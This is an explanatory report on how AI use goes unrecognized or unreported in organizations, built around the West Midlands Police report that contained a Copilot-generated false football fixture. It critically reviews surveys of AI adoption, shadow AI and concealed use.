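# Invisible and embedded AI use in organizations: how it is measured and what it means for oversight

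## What counts as AI use, and who can know about it

Invisible AI use is the use of AI at work that someone with reason to know about it cannot see. A worker may not realize that a program's suggestion comes from an AI model. An employer may have no record that staff use a chatbot, and a customer or a court may receive a document without learning that a model drafted part of it. Much of this use happens through embedded features, which are AI functions built into software with another main purpose, such as a summary button in an email program. Researchers try to count such use, and regulators, auditors and managers try to oversee it, but both tasks depend on someone being able to say when AI was used. In the winter of 2025–26, the head of an English police force was asked that question in Parliament and gave three different answers in six weeks.

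### The West Midlands Police case

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played Maccabi Tel Aviv of Israel with no visiting supporters in the ground. The city council convenes a safety advisory group to advise on safety at large events. On 16 October the group heard West Midlands Police's preferred option and advised cutting the visitors' ticket allocation to zero. Its chair wrote to the club the same day.

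The police report at the center of the later dispute came eight days after the group gave its advice on 16 October. After heavy public criticism of the advice, the group's chair asked the force to set out in writing the information behind its risk assessment, according to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary. The police supplied the report for an additional meeting on 24 October, where the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report could therefore have helped to uphold or overturn the ban, but it could not have caused the original advice.

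Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. The first is the claim that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. No such match took place. Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham beat Olympiacos of Greece on that date. Because West Ham did play that day, a busy reader could more easily miss the error.

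Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first explained the error to the Home Affairs Committee on 1 December 2025. He blamed "social media scraping" and answered "No, not at all" when an MP suggested an AI search (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that staff had found nothing in the intelligence system that football officers share, and had then googled the fixture. "We do not use AI," he said (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had used no AI tools to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force clearly told the inspectors that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", the common name for a false statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one.

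On 12 January Guildford wrote to the committee to correct his evidence. In the letter, reprinted in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026), he names Copilot, says he discovered this on Friday 9 January, and maintains that he had honestly believed the Google explanation.

Some AI material did reach the safety group before it gave its advice. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on 22 February, traces part of a police letter of 10 October to an AI search. The letter made questionable claims about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara also testified that the open-source research had gone into a very early planning meeting, when the force still expected to admit the visiting fans. It is uncertain how much any of this influenced the advice. Cooke found that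 the oral briefing of 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, though he assumed the commanders had them in mind. Guildford agreed with MPs that the tipping point had been a conversation with Dutch police on 1 October.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, wrote on 26 August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision" to ban the supporters. That wording does not fit the order of events in Cooke's letter. Cooke's account is safer to rely on because it is based on recordings of the meetings.

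### How an embedded feature works

An embedded feature starts when the user triggers it, for example by pausing while typing, opening a long email thread or clicking a button. The host program gathers the text it needs, which may be a half-written sentence or the whole thread, and adds instructions that the user never sees, such as "summarize this in a few lines." It sends both to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Small models can run on the user's laptop or phone, but larger ones run on the vendor's servers, so the host program sends the text there and gets the answer back, often within a second or two.

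The host program then displays the result in its own window and typeface, as gray words ahead of the cursor or as a box above the thread. Once the user accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the document, and usually nothing distinguishes it from the surrounding text.

A search assistant first fetches web pages or files and gives them to the model to use in its answer. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the model still composes the sentences. In the police case, Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed to MPs that the shared football system held nothing on Maccabi Tel Aviv playing in Britain. A database with no matching entry returns a blank result, whereas a language model given the same question will often compose an answer anyway. Guildford's account of the search implies that the staff member turned from the database to a language model.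 If so, the database's blank result was more accurate than the model's answer.

Different parties can know different things about how AI was used. The user sees the suggestion but may not know where it came from. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can log the request. The employer has whatever telemetry (data that software or networks automatically record about what is in use) it collects or the vendor shares. Someone reading the finished document has only its text.

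Product names add to the confusion. Microsoft uses "Copilot" for both a stand-alone chat assistant and functions inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Cooke refers only to a "search tool" that uses AI, so it is unclear which version the force's staff member used.

### Kinds of use

*Unrecognized use* occurs when someone uses an AI feature without realizing that it is AI. Surveys of awareness try to measure it, but respondents cannot report what they have not noticed.

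*Shadow AI* is AI used for work without the employer's approval, whether or not the worker hides it. *Concealed use* is AI use that a person knows about and chooses not to report. People often confuse the two, but either can easily occur without the other. An accountant who pastes figures into a free chatbot in full view of her manager, at a firm that has approved no chatbot, is using shadow AI but not concealing it. An accountant at another firm who drafts a report with the firm's licensed assistant, and lets everyone believe he wrote it unaided, is concealing approved use.

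*Unrecorded use* is the broadest of these terms. It covers any AI use missing from the organization's own records, whether the worker hid it, the worker never noticed it, or nobody thought to write it down.

*Consequential use* is AI use that changes a decision or document affecting someone, compared with what would have happened without it. The comparison is hard because nobody can observe the version without AI. The false West Ham match clearly altered the police report, because the sentence about it would not otherwise have been there. Guildford told MPs that it had "no material impact on that document", and people who accept that the sentence was false can still disagree about whether removing it would have changed anybody's mind.

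An *AI inventory* is a list that an organization keeps, and sometimes publishes, of the ways it uses AI. Most inventories count *use cases*. A use case is one purpose for which the organization uses AI, regardless of how many people or decisions it involves, so "drafting correspondence" is one entry whether two clerks or two thousand use AI for it. A *disclosure duty* is a rule that requires a person or organization to say that AI was used. When records don't cover AI use, researchers ask people directly, but surveys are subject to *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. One remedy is the *list experiment*, a survey method that estimates how common a sensitive behavior is without revealing any individual's answer.

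### A grid of two questions

Two questions sort most cases. Does the user know that it is AI? Does the organization have a record of it?

| | The organization has a record | The organization has no record |
|---|---|---|
| **The user knows it is AI** | A policy analyst asks the employer's licensed assistant to shorten a briefing, and the employer lists that purpose in its AI inventory. | A housing officer pastes a tenant's letter into a personal chatbot account on a phone and asks for a draft reply. |
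| **The user does not know it is AI** | A recruiter works down a list of applicants that AI has ranked, and takes it for the order of arrival. The IT department registered the ranking feature when it bought the software. | A receptionist accepts whole phrases from a word processor's autocomplete and assumes that they come from a fixed list. Nobody has registered the feature. |

The grid is useful because it shows whom to ask about each use. The analyst's use will turn up in a survey or in the records. Only the housing officer can report using AI on the phone, so an inquiry into that use depends on the officer's honesty. A survey would miss the recruiter's use, but anyone checking the software register would find the feature at once. Neither the receptionist nor the employer can report the receptionist's use, so an inquiry would have to rely on the vendor's data or the finished text.

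Shadow AI has no cell of its own because approval is separate from both knowledge and records. It can leave a record, as when a network log shows staff visiting a chatbot the employer has never approved. Consequential use can also fall in any cell. The receptionist's autocomplete might change a date in an appointment letter, while the analyst's approved summary might change nothing.

Records of AI use also vary in detail. They may show that an organization pays for a tool, that a particular employee opened it on a particular day, or that it produced a particular sentence in a report. An inventory of use cases provides roughly the first level of detail.

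### Hard cases

A traditional spelling checker compares each word with a stored list and offers the nearest match, and few people would call that AI. Newer checkers pass the whole sentence through a language model and may offer to rewrite it, often under the same colored underline. A sensible place to draw the line is between correcting the writer's words and supplying new ones. A rewrite from "we will repair the roof" to "we aim to repair the roof" changes a promise, regardless of the feature's name. Organizations can define AI use more broadly. Surrey Police and the neighboring Sussex force share a data management and cyber security policy that covers acquiring "solutions that incorporate AI" as well as using tools such as Copilot. That wording includes model-based grammar checkers and much current office software.

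AI summaries on search pages came up in the police hearings. When Guildford said on 6 January that staff had googled the fixture, the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether it had been "the AI function on Google". He replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. It could have been both. Someone who copies the first lines of a results page has used AI if a model wrote those lines, and can honestly report having googled the answer. If they instead scroll past the summary to the club's own list of fixtures, they have not used AI in any sense worth counting, although the model still ran. AI use should be counted by reliance on the output, but a log of web addresses may look the same in both cases.

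A software update can change people's place on the grid without their doing anything. Suppose a council bought a word processor some years ago and listed it as office software, and an update now adds an AI drafting function. The council's entry still reads "office software". An employee who clicks a button labeled as AI knows what it is, but one whose autocomplete starts offering longer phrases may not. "Shadow AI" seems the wrong term for this unless the council's rules require fresh approval for each new AI feature, since the council approved the program and never considered the function. "Unrecorded" describes the situation without implying that anyone did something wrong.

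Someone who only reads a memo that a colleague drafted with AI has not used AI. Counting readers as users would make nearly everyone in a large organization a user, and the count would be of little help to an overseer. It is better to count the use once, where the model's output enters the document, and to ask separately who relied on it. Reliance can matter more than use. Members of the safety advisory group in Birmingham ran no AI search, but they received a report containing AI-generated errors and had no way to tell those sentences from the rest. To address this problem, the inspectorate's final report calls for guidance under which members of such groups declare where they have used AI tools, a mild form of disclosure duty, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

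### Which cell the police case belongs in

Somebody in the force knew by the time of the inspectors' interviews that the search had gone through an AI tool. Whether the person who ran the search knew this when they ran it is not public. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence which "suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised" and that nobody initially disclosed it to Guildford or O'Hara. Deliberate concealment would explain the silence, but so would a staff member who thought of Copilot as a search engine and did not connect it with a question about AI, or a chain of command in which nobody asked the right person.

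The force had a record of Copilot as a tool, but it is not publicly known whether it also had a log of this search that someone could have checked before the hearings. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, obtained minutes of an ethics panel held on 17 September 2025. Another assistant chief constable, Matt Welsted, told the panel that the force already had a written policy on access to Copilot and its permitted uses. He said the tool would go to office-based support staff and not to frontline officers, because of its cost. The JC also reported that Guildford's acting successor, Scott Green, ordered the force to turn Copilot off, so at least some staff had been able to use it.

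Even saying that "the organization knew" is ambiguous here. The committee understands that someone had disclosed the AI use internally by 6 January, the day the force's chief constable told Parliament that there had been none.

Shadow AI is the best-supported label, since unauthorized use meets the definition whether or not anyone hid it. But "unauthorised" could mean that the staff member was not allowed to use the tool at all, or was allowed to use it but not for this purpose. The IOPC alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. Its investigation was still open in August 2026, and the published allegation does not establish whether that person recognized the tool as AI when the false match appeared on the screen.

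## AI features that people and firms do not recognize as AI

An employee who thinks of Copilot as a search engine will sincerely answer "no" to a question about AI use. Survey researchers try to account for this by asking twice, once about AI in general and once about named products or features, and they often treat the difference between the two answers as unrecognized use. The difference can be very large, but some of it comes from people who know what they are using and do not call it AI. In surveys of firms, a narrow question can also leave out AI that everyone at the firm knows about.

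### Six everyday products

The best-known survey of this kind is by the polling company Gallup and Telescope, an organization that backs technology projects. Gallup surveyed 3,975 US adults online between 26 November and 4 December 2024. It recruits its panel through random phone dialing and address sampling instead of accepting volunteers, and it reports a maximum sampling error of 2.6 percentage points. Gallup (2025) found that 99% had used at least one of six common products with AI features in the previous week, but only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in that week.

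Gallup asked the two questions separately (Jones, 2025, *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*). The products included Siri, Google Maps, Instagram, Netflix, eBay and weather apps.

The 64% who "don't realize" they use AI are all the respondents who did not say yes to the general question. Because 1% of respondents had used none of the six products, between 63% and 64% must have used at least one without saying so. The arithmetic is sound, but "unaware" is a less certain description of these people. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". The figure would count as unaware someone who knows roughly how a weather app works but decides that it falls outside that definition. It would also count people who forgot the app, or who heard "AI" and thought only of chatbots.

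Journalists and researchers have since reported the 64% figure differently. Tech Brew reversed it, writing that 64% had reported using AI. Brookings, the Washington research institute, wrote that only 36% realize these products use AI, which is closer to the original finding but still a different claim. Jones reports that most respondents recognized assistants such as Siri and Alexa as AI, while fewer recognized it in weather apps, maps and streaming services. A respondent could know that Siri is AI and still answer no, for instance because they had not used Siri that week. Asking whether people recognize AI in each product is a better way to measure unrecognized use, and it suggests less of it than the 64% figure does.

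A January 2026 survey of 2,000 US adults found a similar pattern for phones. Half the respondents did not think they used AI on their phones, but 86% reported daily use of features that commonly rely on it, according to 97.5 WCOS's *Over 90% Of Americans Using AI Daily But Only 38% Realize It* (2026). Fewer people were unaware of the AI when asked about a particular feature (42% for weather alerts, 35% for call screening and 34% for autocorrect). These numbers come secondhand from a radio station's blog and deserve much less weight than Gallup's, but they are consistent with Jones's account that many people recognize AI once somebody names the feature.

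### AI summaries in search results

None of the products on Gallup's list exists mainly to generate text. The best recent evidence on a feature that does comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, three in ten said they did not, and 10% were not sure. The share who were unsure is the closest thing to a direct measure of failed recognition for an embedded generative feature, but it is rough because some of them may have forgotten, and some who said no may have read a summary without noticing the label.

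About half of the adults in the same survey never use a chatbot, and 60% read the summaries, so at least one in ten must read AI-written search results without using a chatbot. A poll that covered only chatbots would miss these people, though they recognize the summaries.

People associate AI most with chatbots, but they count other technology as AI too. When Pew asked what technology first comes to mind when people think of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only 3% to 4% named search engines. Yet nearly seven in ten said they interact with AI at least several times a week, while half use chatbots. An earlier Pew survey, cited by Brookings, found a similar gap, with 57% saying they interacted with AI that often and 33% saying they had ever used a chatbot. So at least 24% of adults in the earlier survey, and close to a fifth in the newer one, counted something other than a chatbot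 as AI.

### Managers who changed their answers

The clearest workplace evidence comes from a survey of 1,741 managers that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published in autumn 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to Brown's *Report finds employees embrace AI when they see its value*, about 66% at first said that they did not use AI in their jobs or used it only minimally. After the researchers gave these managers examples of AI applications, 43% of them said they did use AI at work, regularly or sometimes.

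In a group of 100 managers, 66 would initially report no or minimal AI use, and about 28 of them (43%) would change their answer after seeing the examples. If the other 34 kept their answers, the number reporting more than minimal use would rise from 34 to 62, although nobody's work had changed.

Brown's heading, "Most people use AI without realizing it", overstates this finding, because 28 in 100 is not a majority. Some of the 28 had first answered "minimal", so they already knew about some of their AI use and only rated it higher afterward.

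When asked about types of AI, 79% of respondents in the same survey said they sometimes or often used consumer products with AI components, such as voice assistants, writing apps, calendar schedulers and office software. This figure may include some use at home, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the same managers' AI use could be reported as 34%, 62% or 79%, depending on how concretely the researchers described the technology.

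Examples can also lead people to overreport AI use. After reading a list of impressive business tools, a manager may feel that the researchers want to hear "sometimes" (social desirability bias). Researchers could check for this by including a program with no AI in the list and counting how many of its users say they use AI because of it. Without such a check, it is best to conclude only that the 28 managers' answers depended on the examples, not that all 28 had realized they were already using AI.

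### Why users miss a feature

Examples of AI features help people recognize AI only if they have seen those features at work. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), a conceptual paper on software design, describes several ways people miss choices that AI has made for them. A program may hide information, as when an email service files a message in a folder the user never opens. It may change a word while the user is looking elsewhere on the screen, or the user may see the change but misunderstand it. If a program always picks the same kind of option, the user may also mistake its choice for a fact.

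Naming a feature in a survey question can help a respondent who saw gray suggested text but thought it came from a fixed list of phrases. It does little for someone who never noticed that a filter had misfiled a message, and who therefore cannot report relying on that filter. Similarly, a recruiter who mistakes an AI ranking for the order of arrival would still answer no to a question about "AI ranking of applicants". Prompted surveys therefore probably undercount features that filter and rank, even if they overcount others.

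### Counting mentions in app reviews

*The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) uses app reviews instead of asking people about AI directly. Kraishan collected 1,484,633 reviews of 422 mobile apps from January 2024 to January 2025 and searched them for 74 terms such as "machine learning" and "smart reply". Kraishan classified 200 of the apps (47.4%) as having AI features, but only 11.9% of the reviews contained any of the terms. Kraishan takes the gap as a sign that users rarely recognize AI or put it into words.

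The comparison is between a share of reviews and a share of apps. About half of the reviews are for apps without AI, where reviewers have no reason to mention it. The relevant figures are the shares of reviews that mention AI, which are 23.7% for AI apps and 0.8% for the others. The 23.7% figure does not measure how many reviewers recognize the AI, since a reviewer who complains about crashes or the price may know that the app uses it.

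A more basic problem is how Kraishan chose the apps. An app entered the AI group if its description, release notes or press coverage pointed to AI features. An app whose maker had quietly added AI would probably have landed in the comparison group, although such apps matter most to a study of invisible AI. The word search is also loose, because "smart" appears in 15.2% of the reviews counted as mentioning AI, and people use that word for many things. The study also has far more reviews than its reported maximum of 1,000 per app would allow, which is 422,000 in total, or 844,000 if the limit applied separately in each of the two app stores.

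Kraishan also argues that people rate an app badly because they notice its AI. AI apps averaged 3.28 stars and the others 3.87, a gap of 0.59. Adding mentions of AI to the statistical model narrowed the gap only to 0.48. The gap reversed after Kraishan added review length, the number of reviews and other controls, so the mentions cannot explain the reversal. The breakdown by category also conflicts with the overall averages. Weighted by the number of reviews, it gives AI apps 3.71 stars and the others 3.30. The study is reasonable evidence that reviewers seldom write about AI, but not of how many people recognize it.

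### The Census Bureau changes its question

One person answers a survey for the whole firm, and has to know what colleagues in other departments are doing. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups of 200,000, with a new round every two weeks. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions". It kept the same examples of AI, including machine learning and voice recognition, so the change is a fairly clean test of how much a question's scope affects the answers.

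The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17% when a few words in the survey question changed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, reports that the share had grown by 3.9 percentage points under the old wording in the year to September 2025. The new wording therefore added about 7 percentage points to measured use, nearly twice that year's growth.

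Allen's breakdown by industry suggests why. In manufacturing, the figure more than doubled, from roughly 5% to 12%. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it rose from about 23% to 33%, a larger increase in percentage points but a much smaller one in proportion. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question because it wasn't using AI to make anything, while a consultant who drafted a client's report with AI was already using it to produce a service.

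The jump therefore does not show that firms discovered AI they had overlooked. The factory's owner may have paid for the advertising tool and used it every day, but could report it only when a question covered marketing. In Gallup's survey, by contrast, people did not think of a product until they heard its name.

### A list of eight technologies

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey across 32 countries that asks firms whether they use any of eight specific technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and text generation, for any purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organizing their business processes and 21% in production. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

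Economists at the St. Louis Fed and their co-authors applied that European relationship to the United States. About 7% of US firms reported using AI in production in early 2025, which implied that 34% used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau later asked a broader question, 17% of firms reported using AI. The shortfall is larger than the difference between 34% and 17%, because the production figure had by then reached 10%, which by the economists' calculation would imply 45.4%.

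The paper suggests that listing specific technologies explains part of the remaining difference. A respondent who sees "speech recognition" may remember the phone system, whereas one who sees "Artificial Intelligence" with a handful of examples may not. Europe's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees had little effect on the difference. Two longer supplements to the Census survey, one covering more technologies and the other more business functions, also found higher rates of AI use than the single question did.

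That is good reason to think lists raise reported use, but the 34% and 45.4% are too unreliable to show by how much. They depend on the assumption that American firms divide their AI use between production and everything else as European firms do. The old American wording mentioned "services", which describes most of the daily work at a law firm or a software company, so it may already have covered much of what a European firm would report under another heading. When the Census Bureau broadened its question, the US figure rose by a factor of 1.7, far less than five.

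For its latest supplement, the bureau replaced one question about applications and technologies with two, one about AI techniques and one about business functions, to make the concepts clearer, according to a filing on omb.report. It also ran two rounds of cognitive tests, in which researchers check how people interpret a draft question.

In October 2026 the Census Bureau had to change the main question again, this time for political reasons. An executive order of 29 September had replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government language (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). From 19 October the bureau asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" and reminded them of the old name (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). It also replaced the examples, which had named techniques, with descriptions of office tasks such as forecasting, customer service and generating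 marketing material.

Reported use barely moved after the change, though it should have jumped if familiar examples always raised it. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that reproduces the Census series, shows 24.6% before the change, 24.2% in the next survey and 25.0% in the one after that. The strange new name may have discouraged some respondents and canceled out the effect of the better examples. Or most firms may have known by late 2026, without the examples, that a text generator counts as AI. Nobody can tell which explanation is right because the bureau changed the name and the examples together.

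### Firms, workers and payrolls

Allen compares three figures for late 2025. The Census survey found that 18% of firms had adopted AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior leaders at US firms, found that firms that had adopted AI employed about 78% of the labor force.

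Figures this far apart can all be correct. In a hypothetical town with ten firms, nine have five workers each and no AI, and the tenth has 455 workers, of whom 150 use AI. In that town, 10% of firms have adopted AI, 91% of the 500 workers work for a firm that has adopted it, and 30% use it themselves.

Similarly, American firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 26.6% of workers, whereas those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56.2%. Large firms also adopt AI more often. Allen therefore considers differences in sampling and unit of analysis the biggest reason for the spread in estimates.

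Weighting by employment does not seem to be enough to get from 18% to 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the Census supplement, which about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Weighting the answers by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Even with that weighting, the rates reach 60% to 70% only among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

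In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger suggests that the figures differ because the surveys cover different mixes of firms. When he and his colleagues reweighted the Census data to resemble the Federal Reserve surveys' mix of firm sizes and industries, they got similarly high numbers. If he is right, the executive survey overrepresents the kinds of firm that adopt AI most, and 78% is too high for the labor force as a whole. Allen treats that figure as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work, which is the safest way to use it. The Census figure also has weaknesses. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the supplement, and in the regular surveys at the end of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI.

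Executives may also say that their firm uses AI when it uses very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Allen notes that the Census Bureau originally worded its question to find significant use, and that respondents may still read it that way. A firm that uses AI for an hour of drafting emails could easily be counted as a user in one survey but not in the other.

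It is unclear how much of the gap between firms' and workers' reported AI use comes from workers not telling their employers. Haltiwanger says that the supplement also asked firms how their workers used AI outside formal business processes, and that this added less than the team had expected. But firms could report only the informal use that their managers knew about. Allen doubts that this unreported use, or shadow AI, still explains much of the gap, because so many executives report adoption. However, an executive whose firm has bought one AI tool can truthfully report adoption without knowing about the others that staff use.

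### Readings from 2026

With the question's wording unchanged, the Census figure rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. This rise is about as large as the earlier jump from the change of question, but it reflects changes at the firms. Most of it is presumably new adoption, though some may come from firms noticing AI in software they already had. Rates differ widely between industries. In May, when the national rate was 19.8%, the rate was 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

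Estimates of AI adoption based on payment records are much higher. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, but "all businesses" is misleading because the data cover only customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, gives the figure as 55.9% and notes that the index misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses. The index also misses embedded features, since a firm that gets a summary button as part of its ordinary office software makes no separate payment for AI. Benaich also cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of them worked at organizations with revenue above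 $1 billion.

| Population | What counts as use | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | The same, averaged over six surveys | To 4 October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses in Ramp's data | A payment for an AI product or service | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
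| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | Regular AI use somewhere in the organization | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
| Employed US adults | Using a chatbot for tasks at work | February 2026 | 38% | Gottfried and colleagues |

The last figure is close to the 41% in the Real-Time Population Survey. Because two separate surveys, one asking about chatbots and the other about generative AI, produced similar results, "about four workers in ten" is one of the more reliable estimates in this field. It covers only use that workers recognize and are willing to report.

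### Do weather apps count?

Much of this unrecognized use arguably comes from defining AI use broadly, and Gallup's 99% clearly does. If checking for rain makes someone an AI user, then nearly everyone is one. The finding that people do not realize it is of no use to an employer or a regulator, because no sensible oversight system would ask staff to record that they had checked a forecast or a map.

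The fact that these features seem ordinary is not a very convincing reason to ignore them altogether. The same route-finding software that is trivial on a shopping trip may matter when a care agency uses it to decide how many minutes a nurse gets with each patient. A better test is what the AI does and whom it affects.

Counting only generative features suits a study of drafting and summarizing, but it is a poor general rule for deciding which AI deserves attention. Generative features matter because they put words into documents that other people rely on. Counting only those would exclude weather apps, but it would also exclude the software that ranks a recruiter's applicants, which may generate no text and can still keep someone from getting an interview.

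Few of the awareness figures can be used when the count is limited to generative AI. Gallup's 64% rests on a list of maps, streaming and similar products, and nobody can recalculate it for generative features alone. The MIT and BCG result is still good evidence that examples change answers, but it is too old to help estimate how many managers now accept AI-written text without knowing it. The January 2026 phone survey's coverage of autocorrect offers at most a hint, because only some versions of autocorrect use a language model. Pew's results on search summaries still apply in full, including the 10% who were unsure.

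The comparison between firms and workers is more reliable, and the gap smaller, when the figure for firms covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Allen reports that firms using these models employed about 54% of the labor force, against 78% for AI of any kind. Since 41% of workers said they used generative AI, the gap shrinks from 37 points to 13. A gap of that size would be expected if many firms have the tools and some of their employees do not use them. The Census Bureau's main series cannot be narrowed this way because its question covers every kind of AI. The supplement does show that workers use generative AI mostly for writing or editing, which 85% of the firms reporting such use cited, according to Bonney and colleagues.

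Writing and editing are also the tasks where embedded features are hardest to tell from ordinary software. None of these surveys measures how often office workers use such features without recognizing them as AI. Researchers could measure this by showing employees a picture of the gray text or the summary box, asking whether they had used it in the past week, and only then asking what they thought had produced it.

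## AI use that employees know about and do not report

Showing employees a picture of a summary box may remind them of AI they had used without recognizing it, but it will not help when they know they used a chatbot and would rather not say so. Counting this concealed use depends on honest answers and clear questions. Many survey questions do not distinguish between three behaviors: using a tool the employer has not approved, breaking a policy, and hiding the use.

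Breaking a policy is different from using shadow AI or concealing AI use. A paralegal who opens a free chatbot at a firm with no rules on AI is using an unapproved tool but breaking no policy. If she pastes a client's medical records into the assistant her firm licenses, she has probably broken the firm's data rules, even though the tool is approved. Licensing a better tool might stop her from using the free chatbot, but it would not keep the medical records out of the assistant.

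Coverage of a 2026 survey shows how easily people confuse these behaviors. The polling company Wakefield Research questioned 1,250 office professionals for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations. According to PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), two-thirds of those who had ever used AI for work had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. The headline of TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes two-thirds of office workers as "secretly using banned AI tools", but the 66% does not measure secrecy. The 38% who had shared AI-assisted work without disclosing the AI use are a better guide to how many people hide it.

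Many of the rule-breakers had not kept their use secret. Of this group, 53% said they had received informal feedback because of it, and 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. If these answers are accurate, employers had warned or disciplined nearly a third of all the AI users in the survey (48% of 66%). That is hard to believe and is a reason to treat the survey's other figures with caution.

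### The 47-country study

The largest survey to cover all three behaviors comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 32,352 were employees, according to Gillespie and Lockey's article for general readers, *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*.

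Fifty-eight percent of the employees said they regularly and intentionally used AI at work, where "regularly" included once every few months. Only 31% used it weekly or daily, and 27% never used it.

Among employees who use AI, 44% had used it in ways that went against their organization's policies or guidelines, 61% had avoided revealing that they used it, and 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. These totals include people who answered "rarely". Without them, the figures fall to 31%, 42% and 39%. As a share of all employees, including the 27% who never use AI, the 61% becomes about 45% and the 44% becomes about 32%.

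It is also unclear which policies people thought they had broken. Only 40% said their organization had a policy on generative AI, including 6% who said it had banned the technology. Another 19% did not know whether there was a policy. Some of those who admitted breaking policy may have been thinking of older confidentiality rules, and others may have been guessing. Among AI users, 56% had used a tool at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. This figure is 66% in the general-interest article, but 56% in both the text and the chart of the full report.

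Gillespie and colleagues found that breaking policy and uploading sensitive material were most common among employees who reported a ban on generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. They suggest that bans may not work. That is possible, but some of the difference follows from the definition, because employees without a policy cannot break one. Employers may also have imposed bans because staff were already uploading confidential files.

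### Surveys from 2026

Surveys published in 2026 produce very different estimates of shadow AI. *1 in 3 professionals are using unauthorized AI on the job* (Balakrishnan, 2026) and *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (HCAMag) report estimates at the low end, the first from a Thomson Reuters survey and the second from a survey by the computer maker Lenovo. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports a higher figure from BlackFog, a security company. *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (Help Net Security) gives results by seniority from a survey by the technology company TrustedTech.

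| Sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of organizations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | Using AI outside the oversight of IT teams | One-fifth to one-third | HCAMag |
| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 workers in law, accounting and compliance, in 62 countries | Using unauthorized AI | About 34% | Balakrishnan |
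| BlackFog | 2,000 employees of companies with more than 500 staff, in the UK and US | Using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved | 49% | IT Brief New Zealand |
| TrustedTech | Decision-makers and other employees, in the UK and US | Using shadow AI | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of others | Help Net Security |
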